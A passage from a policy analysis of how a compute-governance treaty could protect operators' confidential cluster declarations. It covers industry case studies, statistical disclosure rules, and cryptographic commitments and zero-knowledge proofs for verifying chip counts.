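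Operator C is much smaller and harder to find from outside. Suppose a leak would cost C $5 million and the authority has a 10% chance of noticing a missing declaration. With the same fine, filing cost and 5% leak risk as before, C's expected cost is $1.25 million if it reports and $1.5 million if it withholds, so it reports. If filing cost $2 million, C would withhold even with no risk of a leak. So better confidentiality might persuade A to report, but C might need a shorter form.

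If A reports quarterly and each declaration carries an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 7.8%. A's expected loss from leaks is then about $15.5 million, and preparing the four declarations costs another $4 million. A single fine with an expected value of $7.5 million wouldn't be enough to make A report. If A were fined separately for each missing declaration, with a 50% chance of detection each time, the expected penalty would rise to $30 million.

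Real fines can be far smaller. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which BIS planned to use for its cluster reports, sets a maximum fine of $10,000 for willfully refusing to provide information. A large company would hardly notice that amount, but the section also allows up to a year in prison, which is likely to make managers take the law more seriously than the fine alone would.

### Other ways to resist

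The model gives a company only two choices, but an operator that worries about leaks has several others:

- **Lobbying.** It can ask for a higher threshold, fewer questions or stricter secrecy before the law takes effect.
- **A narrow reading of the law.** It can report only what the wording clearly requires. Under the MIRI draft, an operator might argue that two neighboring buildings are separate sites with links too slow to count as one cluster.
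- **Litigation.** It can challenge the reporting duty in court, as drug companies did in Oregon, and ask a judge to suspend the duty until the case ends.
- **Relocation.** It can put its next cluster in a country outside the treaty, if export controls allow it to take the chips there.

A count of missing declarations would not capture every way companies respond to weak protection. If operators persuaded a legislature to drop expansion plans from the form, every company could comply fully and the authority would still know less. Lobbying can also improve a law, since a company that asks for secure storage may be trying to make reporting safe rather than avoid it.

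The model also leaves out reasons to cooperate. A company might report to win a government's goodwill, to show customers that it obeys the law or to make sure that its competitors face the same rules.

### Chemical and drug companies

Chemical makers actively supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their trade associations advised negotiators for years, and some companies opened their plants for practice inspections. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the industry's main American trade group, campaigned for it.

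The detailed confidentiality annex probably made it easier for the industry to support the treaty, but the industry had other reasons too. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join, and the association warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. Many chemical makers also wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons, which Iraq had used in the 1980s. A company with all of these reasons might have backed the treaty even if it had protected their information somewhat less.

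The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to facilities. The drug makers' association PhRMA opposed routine visits, partly because inspectors could learn how companies made their products. It was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions.

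The protocol's confidentiality rules were not weak. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, compared the draft of early 2000 with the chemical treaty's annex and printed both texts. The two were similar, but the protocol was stricter in several places:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft biological weapons protocol |
|---|---|---|
| New staff clearance | The state receives 30 days' notice | The state can refuse within 30 days |
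| Individual secrecy agreements | Last five years after the employee leaves | Have no time limit |
| Record of who opened a file | No storage period in the annex | Kept for 10 years |
| Use of information by the organization | No express limit in the matching clause | Only for the purposes of the protocol |

Pearson and Sims attributed some of the extra wording to greater concern about confidentiality in these negotiations. They worried that it might restrict the new organization too much, though they thought the organization could still work effectively. Few disputes over confidentiality remained, with four bracketed passages in the article and six in its annex.

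The United States nevertheless rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001. Its representative, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the draft would put confidential business information and national security at risk and would not make cheating easier to detect. Either the government's worry about its own biodefense work or its doubts about the value of the inspections could have led it to reject the protocol without any pressure from drug companies.

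The difference between the two industries may have more to do with inspections than with how declarations are stored. Strict storage rules don't help a drug company if an inspector can learn a valuable process by walking through the plant. An inspection could also lead the public to think the company was suspected of making weapons. A promise to protect the register might win operator A's support for declarations but not for resident inspectors.

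### The American request for chip data

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the semiconductor supply chain about their inventories, delivery times and largest customers for each product. Answers were voluntary and due by 8 November. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other tools if companies didn't respond. Companies could mark sensitive answers as confidential and submit a separate public version.

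TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips, answered by the deadline but said it had not revealed information about specific customers. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix answered after their government raised their concerns with Washington, and they reportedly withheld customer details too. The department received more than 150 responses. In January 2022 it published combined results, which showed that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days.

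Under the simple model, no company would have answered, because there was no fine for refusing. Those that did may have feared that the government would make the request compulsory, or wanted good relations with it. Buyers short of chips also had an obvious reason to describe the shortage.

The missing customer data is some evidence that companies resist most when the information is most sensitive. They may fear a leak, but chip makers also promise their customers confidentiality and have little excuse to break that promise for a voluntary request. TSMC could therefore have refused even if it was confident in the department's security. A compulsory declaration would make disclosure easier for operator A, since contracts often allow a company to disclose what the law requires. The law could also override any tenant contract that doesn't allow this.

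The South Korean companies might also have worried that US officials would use the information to help American competitors, since the US government was trying to expand domestic chip production. Encryption and access logs wouldn't remove that concern.

### The BIS proposal

The 2024 BIS proposal to collect quarterly reports on large clusters is weaker evidence. Companies and trade groups could submit comments until 11 October 2024, but the rule never took effect, so no operator had to decide whether to report or withhold information.

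Comments on a proposed rule are also a poor guide to what companies would do. BIS had asked how it should collect and store the data, so a company could raise security concerns while intending to comply. A company that disliked the rule for another reason, such as its cost, could emphasize trade secrets because that objection sounds more reasonable than a complaint about paperwork.

The mandatory survey that BIS sent to AI developers in January 2024 would be a better test, because companies had a legal duty to answer it. There is no known public record of how many companies answered or how complete their answers were.

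### Energy reporting by European data centers

Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers to report their energy use, water use and other environmental measures. The rule covers sites whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, and the first reports were due by 15 September 2024, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. At the Colossus 2 ratio used earlier, 500 kilowatts would power about 590 H100-equivalents. Most large AI clusters in Europe would therefore be on sites that have to report, although the EU doesn't ask how many AI chips the sites have.

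In its first draft of the detailed rules, from December 2023, the European Commission already planned to publish only combined figures. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope then proposed, in identical words, a new article that would classify all information on individual sites as confidential, so that nobody could obtain it through an access request. The final text of March 2024 included the article almost word for word. Video Games Europe also sought the change, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*.

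The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is true of the plan to publish only totals, but the ban on releasing individual figures was new. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by environmental law specialists, adds that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and meeting papers and did not adopt everything Microsoft and DigitalEurope requested.

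Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons in the submission that Landmark Chambers reproduces. It said competitors could use figures on electricity use and data traffic to see which markets were growing fastest and where to invest. It also said an attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth could estimate how much traffic would overwhelm it, and one who could follow traffic at short intervals could check whether an attack was working.

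These are specific risks, and the commercial one resembles how a rival could use operator A's power capacity figure. But they don't apply equally to all the data. A site's bandwidth could help an attacker in a way that its annual water use probably couldn't. The clause still protects both, along with everything else an operator reports about an individual site.

### How many sites reported

The reporting rate was low despite the strict secrecy. About 770 sites filed, or 36% of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, which summarizes a June 2025 technical report for the Commission. Schmidt and Joyner found that the Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

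People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that officials feared operators would stop reporting if each site's figures became public. The Commission adopted the confidentiality clause six months before the first deadline, so operators already had a legal promise of secrecy when they decided whether to file. Fear of publication therefore can't fully explain the low filing rate. The low rate doesn't disprove the officials' concern, though, because even fewer sites might have filed without the clause.

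Some operators may have doubted the promise. Others may have been unaware of the new duty, lacked the right meters or expected no penalty. National governments also caused delays. The Journal found that Ireland, which has many large data centers, had missed the first two rounds of a related requirement to publish data centers' energy performance at national level. Because that failure was the state's, it is weak evidence of what Irish operators feared.

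Dutch filings offer a clue about why companies leave information out. According to Uptime Institute's *UII Update 411* (2025), 27% of the facilities that reported in the Netherlands omitted their total energy use and the energy used by their computing equipment. These facilities had 48% of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the facilities that gave the figures.

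The Dutch pattern fits commercial sensitivity better than the cost of measuring energy. If cost were the main problem, small sites should have left out the figures more often than large ones, because they have fewer staff and less money. Another possible explanation is that many large sites rent space to companies that run their own equipment, and the landlord may not know exactly how much electricity it uses. Comparing landlords with companies that run their own sites would help to separate this explanation from commercial sensitivity.

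### The dispute over the secrecy clause

Operators had some reason to doubt that the EU's promise would last. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, and their main concern was the Aarhus Convention. One of the scholars, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, said authorities should decide case by case which facts deserve commercial protection.

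Landmark Chambers reached a similar view based on two earlier decisions. In a 2010 case from the Netherlands, the EU's highest court held that authorities must weigh the public interest against the reasons for secrecy in each request, and that a law can set criteria for this but can't settle the outcome in advance. The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee later found that Slovakia had broken the treaty by declaring whole categories of nuclear information confidential. The Commission could argue that the data center clause relies on the treaty's exception for commercial information, but that exception also requires officials to consider the public interest.

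The Commission has defended the clause in practice. In early 2025 a senior official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep individual sites' data confidential, according to Schmidt and Joyner. Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) asked all 27 member states for the data and the Commission for a sample. They describe the response as a "wall of silence".

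Political pressure grew during 2026. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to remove it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). In September, Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, complained to the Aarhus committee, which was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). Its decision is not publicly known, and the official figures for individual sites were still secret in early December.

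By then journalists had published their own estimates. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) described a public database of about 2,900 active and planned data centers in 32 countries, with estimates of energy, water and emissions for thousands of them. The journalists and their partners used commercial sources, planning documents, national databases, company statements and satellite images. Strict secrecy kept the exact figures from the public but didn't stop outsiders from estimating them.

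The dispute shows a danger in promising too much secrecy for a compute register. Suppose a law promises operator A complete secrecy, A declares its clusters, and a court then orders the government to release part of the file. A would have reported believing the risk of a leak was 2% when it was actually higher. Other operators might distrust the next promise, even if it were legally sound. A narrower promise that courts would uphold could encourage more reporting over several years than a broad one they might strike down.

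### Research on international organizations

In the best-known research on this question, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can often get more information by keeping what it receives secret. A government may know that another state is breaking the rules but stay silent, because sharing the evidence would reveal how its spies work or expose commercially sensitive facts. An organization with a good confidentiality system can use the evidence without releasing it widely.

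The theory predicts that stronger confidentiality systems should lead to more frequent disclosure of sensitive information, which should in turn improve international cooperation, according to a chapter summary for *Secrets in Global Governance*. To test this, Carnegie and Carson conducted interviews and collected new data on how 106 international organizations handle sensitive information, according to the *Spring 2021 (35.1) Review* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2021). They also studied nuclear weapons, trade, foreign investment and war crimes in more detail.

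Their nuclear study, also published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, is the closest to a compute treaty. It examines intelligence disclosures to the IAEA before and after the agency strengthened its protection of such material. Governments shared more intelligence afterwards and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell, which supports both predictions.

It is harder to know how much of the change came from better protection. The IAEA began to make more use of intelligence after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in 1991. That discovery also gave governments a strong new reason to help the agency find hidden facilities, so they might have shared more even without better safeguards. Researchers also can count only the disclosures they learn about, and a very effective confidentiality system would hide some of them, so the true effect could be larger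 than the measured one.

Operator A also faces a different choice from the governments in the nuclear findings. A government that gives the IAEA intelligence about a rival's hidden reactor is reporting on someone else, usually because it wants the agency to act. Operator A would be reporting on itself because the law required it to, and would gain little from doing so. Confidentiality can remove a reason not to report, but it works best when the informant already wants to report.

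Carnegie and Carson's work on trade and investment is closer to A's position, since the sensitive facts there often belong to companies. But a company in a trade dispute usually wants its government to win, so it has a reason to provide evidence. The research is therefore better evidence that secrecy would help governments tell a compute treaty's secretariat about clusters they suspect others of hiding than that it would persuade A to declare its own clusters.

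### Cost, regulation and bargaining

Companies that object to reporting on grounds of confidentiality may have other motives. The simplest is cost, since measuring energy use, checking serial numbers and updating a declaration every 90 days all take staff time, and a small operator may have no one assigned to do this work. If cost is the main reason, filing rates should be lowest among small sites and rise when the authority simplifies the form. The EU's overall filing rate could fit this explanation, but the Dutch figures on missing energy data do not.

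Fear of regulation is another motive for resisting reporting. The EU will use its data center indicators to set minimum performance standards, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026). The trade association DigitalEurope called such standards premature and potentially harmful in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026). An operator of an inefficient site might therefore not want officials to have its figures at all.

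A company that fears only its competitors should be willing to report to the Commission and national authorities if they keep the figures secret, while one that fears regulation has a reason to withhold the figures even from officials who never leak. The Commission offered European operators strict confidentiality, and most sites still didn't file, so fear of competitors seems unlikely to be the main reason for most of the missing reports.

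The two motives can overlap. Published figures let residents and journalists compare sites, which can create pressure for stricter rules. Stanciuc reported that data centers in the EU will receive letter grades for water use, clean power and energy efficiency from summer 2027, under a scheme the Commission published in September 2026. Lighthouse Reports objects that these grades replace totals with ratios. A very large, efficient site could get a good grade while using more electricity than a small town.

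Companies could fear regulation much more under a compute treaty. The declarations in the MIRI draft would help the secretariat enforce limits on AI training, so an operator that planned to exceed those limits would have a strong reason to hide its chips. Only a high chance of detection and a severe penalty could persuade it to report them, however well the treaty protected confidential information.

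Companies may also say that a law would expose their trade secrets as a way to bargain for a weaker one, and officials can't easily check how much harm a leak would cause. The concern may still be real. One sign of bargaining is a request to protect facts that the company has already published or that nobody could use against it. Another is continued opposition after the government has offered the protection the company asked for. Microsoft's request had elements of both bargaining and real concern, since it covered every reported indicator but also described specific ways in which rivals and attackers could use some of them.

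### What the cases can show about cause

In none of these episodes did a law force companies to hand over sensitive data with little or no protection:

| Episode | Protection on offer | What companies did | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Detailed annex | Helped to shape the treaty and supported it | Trade restrictions on non-members, reputation |
| Biological weapons protocol | Similar rules, stricter in places | Opposed routine visits | Fear of what inspectors would see |
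| Chip supply request, 2021 | Confidential filing | Answered but withheld customer data | Contracts, no fine for refusing |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | Secrecy under section 705(d) | Could only comment | Cost, dislike of regulation |
| EU energy reports | Strict secrecy, legally disputed | Lobbied for the clause; 36% of sites filed | Cost, weak enforcement, fear of standards |

The comparison includes no clear example of weak protection, so it can't show how much resistance weak protection causes. It does show that strong written protection isn't enough to make companies report or to win their support. Chemical makers were supportive and drug makers were opposed, even though the confidentiality rules were similar, so something else must explain much of that difference.

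Corporate pressure may explain the absence of weakly protected cases. Companies often demand confidentiality before a law takes effect, as they did in the EU, and governments often agree. Resistance to weak protection would then appear mainly as lobbying, and researchers who looked only at filing rates would miss it. This is probably the best reason to take the argument seriously, but it implies that companies are more likely to lobby over the text of a compute law than to refuse to obey it in large numbers.

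The EU could soon provide better evidence. If the Commission had to release individual sites' electricity figures but could keep their data traffic secret, researchers could compare how often operators reported each figure before and after the change. If only electricity reporting fell, that would support the theory that publicity discourages reporting. Researchers would also need to check whether fines or inspections had changed at the same time, and whether the fall was larger at sites with close competitors.

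A national authority could run a similar test before a compute treaty took effect. It could offer a randomly chosen group of operators a more secure way to file, with the most sensitive records staying on their own sites, and give another group a shorter form. If large operators responded mainly to the secure option and small ones to the shorter form, the authority would know to spend money on security for large operators and on simpler filing for small ones. A voluntary trial would still miss the operators most determined to hide, so the authority would also have to search for undeclared clusters.

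## Can a declaration be checked while revealing less?

Operator A would have less to fear from a leak if the secretariat held fewer facts that a rival could use. But the secretariat has to check that a country has declared all its chips and isn't using them for forbidden training. Most ways of hiding information from a thief also hide it from an inspector. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff: a state must reveal information to show that it is complying, and may feel less secure as a result.

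### Collecting fewer facts

A government could leave some facts off the declaration form. The MIRI draft asks for each cluster's interconnects, but asking only whether the links carry more than 25 gigabits a second would often be enough to decide whether chips count as one cluster. Operator A could then keep its network design private. But inspectors would find it harder to judge remotely whether the whole site could train one large model, and would have to visit to find out.

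Serial numbers are harder to do without. Suppose an operator with two sites has secretly moved 1,000 chips from the first site to a hidden cluster. Before inspectors visit the first site, the operator could replace the missing chips with 1,000 from the second, and the count would be correct. Inspectors who recorded serial numbers would notice the same chips at both sites.

Size bands hide an exact count. If A declared only a band of 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, a thief would learn little more than satellite estimates already show. But A could add almost 80,000 H100-equivalents without changing its declaration. On the assumptions used earlier for A's training capacity, those extra chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is enough to matter under a treaty that limits training, so bands would suit the copy given to other governments or the public better than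 the secretariat's copy.

Bands also reveal when an operator crosses a boundary. If A grows by 30,000 a quarter, it passes 200,000 in the third quarter, and anyone reading the figures would see its band change. In a country with only three operators, each might be alone in its band, so leaving out the names wouldn't hide who was growing.

Expansion plans lose much of their commercial value with time, so a government could hold A's plan for a year before sending it to the secretariat. Inspectors don't need the plan to count the chips A already has. The delay would give them less time to prepare for a large expansion, though the MIRI draft's 14-day transfer notices would still give some warning. Inspectors also couldn't rule out that A had rewritten the plan afterwards to match what it built. Delaying only the public release would avoid both problems.

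Storing names and figures separately, under a coding system like the OPCW's, would protect small operators such as C against a thief who got into only one of the databases. It would also slow down analysts, who would need permission to link the names to the figures before comparing a satellite image with the declared figure.

If A's network diagrams and tenant contracts stayed at the data center, as similar papers can stay at a chemical plant, analysts at headquarters couldn't compare them with papers from other sites or study them again after the visit. A could also replace a diagram before the inspectors came back.

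### Managed access at a data center

Under managed access, inspectors check what the treaty covers while the operator keeps unrelated secrets out of sight. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections list ways to do this, such as removing papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country also accompany inspectors at all times.

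At A's site, staff could cover the labels that show which tenant uses which racks, switch off monitors and hide unreleased equipment. An escort could take any photographs and check them with the inspectors before the visit ended. The inspectors would still need to count the servers, open some of them and read the serial numbers.

Inspectors could open a random sample of servers rather than every one. Suppose A declares that its chips are all H100s in eight-chip servers, which makes 15,000 servers. If 1% of the servers secretly held faster chips, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If only ten servers held faster chips, the chance of finding one would fall to about 18%. The inspectors must choose the servers themselves, since A could otherwise steer them away from the altered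 ones.

Inspectors can't find a hidden room by opening servers. Baker and colleagues suggest copying an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors check a building's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no such rooms. If the building is already finished, inspectors could compare the power it draws with what the declared chips should need. Both checks would reveal more about A's site than a chip count does.

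Managed access also creates disputes that inspectors can't easily settle, because they can't tell whether a cover hides a tenant's name or a rack of undeclared chips without lifting it. As a compromise in exceptional cases, the chemical treaty allows only individual inspectors into certain parts of a site. The inspected party would then have to worry about what one inspector remembers, rather than what a whole team does.

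### Publishing a national total

A government might want to publish its national total so that the public could see how much computing power the country has. Statistical offices face a similar problem with business surveys, because the total for an industry with few firms can expose the largest one. Many of them use the p-percent rule. They subtract the two largest contributors from the total and withhold it if what remains is below p% of the largest:

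withhold if total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

The rule focuses on the second-largest firm because that firm can estimate the largest firm's figure most closely. In the three-operator example, the total is 164,000 H100-equivalents. B subtracts its own 40,000 and estimates A at 124,000, which is 3.3% too high. C subtracts only 4,000, so it estimates A at 160,000, which is 33% too high.

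B's estimate of A is too high by the size of C's cluster, because C is the only other operator. At p = 10, the combined count of all operators other than A and B must be at least 12,000, or 10% of A's count. C has only 4,000, so the government withholds the total. With two more operators of C's size, the combined count would reach 12,000 and the government could publish a total of 172,000. B would then estimate A at 132,000, which is 10% too high.

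A's growth would soon stop publication again. After one quarter A would have 150,000 H100-equivalents, so the remainder would have to be at least 15,000, and the government would have to withhold the new total of 202,000. Anyone who knew the rule could guess from the missing figure that the largest operator had grown faster than the small ones. Keeping the value of p secret, as statistical offices often do, makes such guesses harder.

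A reader could also recover a withheld total by subtraction if the secretariat published a worldwide figure and the total for every other country, so the secretariat would have to withhold at least one more country's total. The p-percent rule also assumes that competitors don't pool what they know. If B and C did so in the three-operator country, they could work out A's count exactly.

Inspectors lose nothing under this rule because they still see the individual entries, but the rule disadvantages the public, particularly researchers who want to compare official totals with their own estimates.

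### Sealing entries with a commitment

With a cryptographic commitment, A could hand over a short code that commits it to its figures without revealing them. If A disclosed the figures later, inspectors could use the code to check that A hadn't changed them.

Researchers on nuclear arms control have worked on this idea because states are also reluctant to declare their weapons, as Glaser and Philippe observed in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). The United States had asked for a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons, which could have served as a target list if talks collapsed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten applied the idea to this case in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), proposing that North Korea seal the whole declaration at the start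 and reveal it one site at a time.

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a message of any length into a code of fixed length, typically 256 or 512 bits. The same message always gives the same code, but even a small change gives a very different one. With a sound modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a random message from its code, or to find two messages with the same code.

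For the three-operator country, the escrow could work like this:

1. The national authority writes an entry for each operator, adds a long random number to each one and hashes it. This gives a code for A, a code for B and a code for C. An empty entry, also with a random number, provides a fourth code.
2. The authority joins A's code to B's and hashes the pair. It does the same with C's code and the empty one, which leaves two codes.
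3. It joins those two codes and hashes them to get a single code, called the root.
4. It lodges the root with the secretariat and keeps everything else.
5. When inspectors visit A, the authority gives them A's entry and random number, B's code, and the joint code for C and the empty entry. The inspectors hash A's entry, repeat the joining and hashing, and check that they get the root they already hold.

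If the authority had changed A's count from 120,000 to 119,999 in the meantime, the inspectors would get a different root. They would learn nothing about B's or C's figures. This structure, called a Merkle tree or hash tree, works well for large registers. To open one entry out of a million, the authority would have to supply only about 20 other codes, because each level has half as many codes as the level below.

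The random numbers are essential because a chip count is easy to guess, and Philippe and colleagues note that a hash hides a message only if the message is hard to guess. If the authority hashed the number 120,000 without a random number, B could hash every whole number from 1 to 1 million on an ordinary computer and find the match within seconds. Satellite estimates would narrow the search to about 82,000 numbers. A full entry contains more than a count, but B might already know A's address and chip type and need to guess only the rest.

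With a 256-bit random number in the entry, B would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possibilities for every chip count it wanted to test, which no computer could do. The authority would have to keep the random number secret until it opened the entry, and use a new one each time.

Philippe and colleagues add another random number, chosen by the inspectors. The host couldn't have known this number beforehand, so if an entry contains it, the host must have sealed that entry after receiving it. Philippe and colleagues also put one sealed message inside another, so that a state could first reveal a site's location and then reveal its contents just before the inspection. A's outer message could give its location, the next one its chip count and the innermost one its expansion plan.

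Commitments would fix two weaknesses of the simpler methods. If A sealed its plan right after making it and opened it a year later, inspectors could tell whether A had changed the plan in between. A could also submit a code for each network diagram it kept on site, so that inspectors would notice if A replaced one.

For North Korea, the tree has a place for each of the 151,200 points on a map grid, although experts expected only about 100 to 200 sites. Each place holds a sealed message that either describes a site or confirms that there is none. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether its declaration listed a site there. Inspectors could visit a declared site later, but an undeclared one would require a special inspection.

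A compute treaty could use the same procedure with a finer grid, since the North Korean grid points are roughly a mile apart and several data centers can be within a mile of one another. Asking about a particular point would also show the host which site foreign intelligence was watching.

Such an escrow would greatly limit what the secretariat could learn. Until the authority opened an entry, analysts couldn't add up the country's chips, compare A's count with a satellite image or notice that C had suddenly grown.

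### Proving something about sealed figures

A zero-knowledge proof could restore part of what the secretariat loses. It lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. If the treaty limits the country to 200,000 H100-equivalents, the national authority could prove that the sealed counts of A, B and C total no more than that, without opening any of them.

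A type of commitment that supports addition, the Pedersen commitment, helps to explain how this is possible. To seal a chip count x, the authority chooses a secret random number r and calculates gˣhʳ. Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the authority keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. When it multiplies the three sealed counts together, the exponents add up:

g¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰hᵃ × g⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰hᵇ × g⁴⁰⁰⁰hᶜ = g¹⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰hᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ

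The authority announces the total of 164,000 and the sum of its three random numbers, a + b + c. Anyone can then check the equation, which doesn't reveal how the total divides among the operators. The method is safe only if nobody knows how to write h as a power of g, because someone who did could open a sealed count as any number they liked.

The authority could still cheat by sealing a negative number. A false entry of minus 50,000 would bring the total down to 114,000, and the equation would still hold. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out by showing that every sealed count is zero or more. It can also show that the total is no more than 200,000 without revealing the exact figure. If the exact total were revealed, B could subtract its own 40,000 to find the combined count of the others, however carefully the authority had sealed the entries.

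The codes in a hash tree don't add up in this way, so a proof about them has to work through every step of the hash function, which takes much more computing. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a prototype, built by Perry and Daniil Zhukov, that produces such proofs for American and Russian warheads. Whenever a warhead is moved or serviced, its owner seals a record of the event and proves that the record obeys the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time.

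Generating each proof took about 33 minutes on a rented cloud server, after about four minutes of preparation. Checking one took less than 25 milliseconds. That would be fast enough for declarations every 90 days and for transfer notices given 14 days ahead. The prototype uses SHA-256, the American standard hash function, but one designed for such proofs would need less than a hundredth as many steps.

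Perry chose slower functions for political reasons. The prototype joins the codes from an American and a Russian hash function, so neither country has to trust the other's. To change a sealed record without detection, a cheat would have to defeat both functions. But simply joining the codes doesn't give secrecy the same protection, since a flaw in either function might expose the record. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that preserve both secrecy and tamper detection. The United States and China would need to agree on a similar arrangement.

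The parties would also have to carry out a one-time setup together to create the public values that the proofs depend on. Anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create those values could forge a proof.

Opening some records can also reveal facts in others. In the warhead system, if an opened record shows maintenance and not transport, the reader knows the previous record lists the same location. Similarly, if A opened its current chip count and its latest delivery, a reader could calculate the count before that delivery. The secretariat would therefore have to consider what it already knew about A before asking for another field.

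### True and complete entries

Cryptography cannot prove that an entry is true. If A seals a count of 80,000 chips when it has 120,000, the root, the openings and the proof about the total will all be valid, because they concern only the numbers A supplied.

Perry's system relies on the databases that the American and Russian governments already use to track their warheads. The argument for trusting these databases is that falsifying them would make it easier to lose a weapon, and that satellites or spies might expose the contradictions. Cluster operators also need accurate inventories, for accounting and insurance, but they could keep a second, false list for the treaty at much less risk than a government that might lose track of its warheads.

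Commitments make lying riskier because a country must decide what to lie about before it knows which entries inspectors will ask to open. Suppose it seals entries for 100 sites and five are false. Inspectors who open 20 at random and count the chips at those sites have about a 68% chance of finding at least one false entry. If the country chose the 20, it could leave out all five false entries. Philippe and colleagues say that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

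Random inspections of sealed entries can't find a cluster that nobody declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden clusters would be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computing. It cites research suggesting that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Operator C, with 4,000, is below that level.

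Business records help identify who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, though knowing the owner doesn't always reveal the location. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, no new chips could reach hidden clusters, so inspectors would need to search for those clusters only at the start. The secretariat could also match the serial numbers that suppliers reported selling against those that operators declared. Sealing the serial numbers would complicate this matching, because an operator and its supplier would produce different codes for the same serial number if each added its own random number. Using a shared secret key instead would make the codes match, but anyone who stole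 the key could guess serial numbers by trying them in sequence.

### What exists and what remains to be built

Inspectors could start with little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, that governments could immediately send inspectors to count chips and install cameras if the host country gave them access. The cameras would mainly show whether declared chips left the building.

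Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that could prove roughly where they are by replying to servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several such measurements could show that a chip was still in the right region without revealing its address. But anyone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies could fake its location, so the method would probably require chips that are harder to tamper with. Inspectors also couldn't use the method to find out which building to visit.

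Much of the other research concerns what companies do with their chips, where the secrets include model weights and training code. Baker and colleagues discuss confidential computing, a security feature in some AI chips. Two parties can give encrypted data to a program that both have examined, and the chip runs the program without showing either party the other's data. An inspector could test a company's model this way and receive only a pass or fail result.

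The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. They cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. A pilot between cooperative partners is also a much easier test than an inspection in which a government might attack the hardware.

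A declaration could be checked on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides protect. The inspecting side supplies the machines and guards them against tampering. The inspected side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. The inspected side's data could go in, but only a short answer could come out. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among what governments still need to build, along with suitable network monitors, sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures.

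They also suggest having an AI system carry out the inspection, adapting its tests as it goes, and then wiping its memory, which can't be done with a human inspector. In 2025 they thought it was unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough for this. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system.

Network monitoring has received more attention since then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a cluster. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the cluster was used, but they would need further checks to establish whether A's account of its work was correct and whether the work complied with the treaty. The method doesn't address undeclared clusters.

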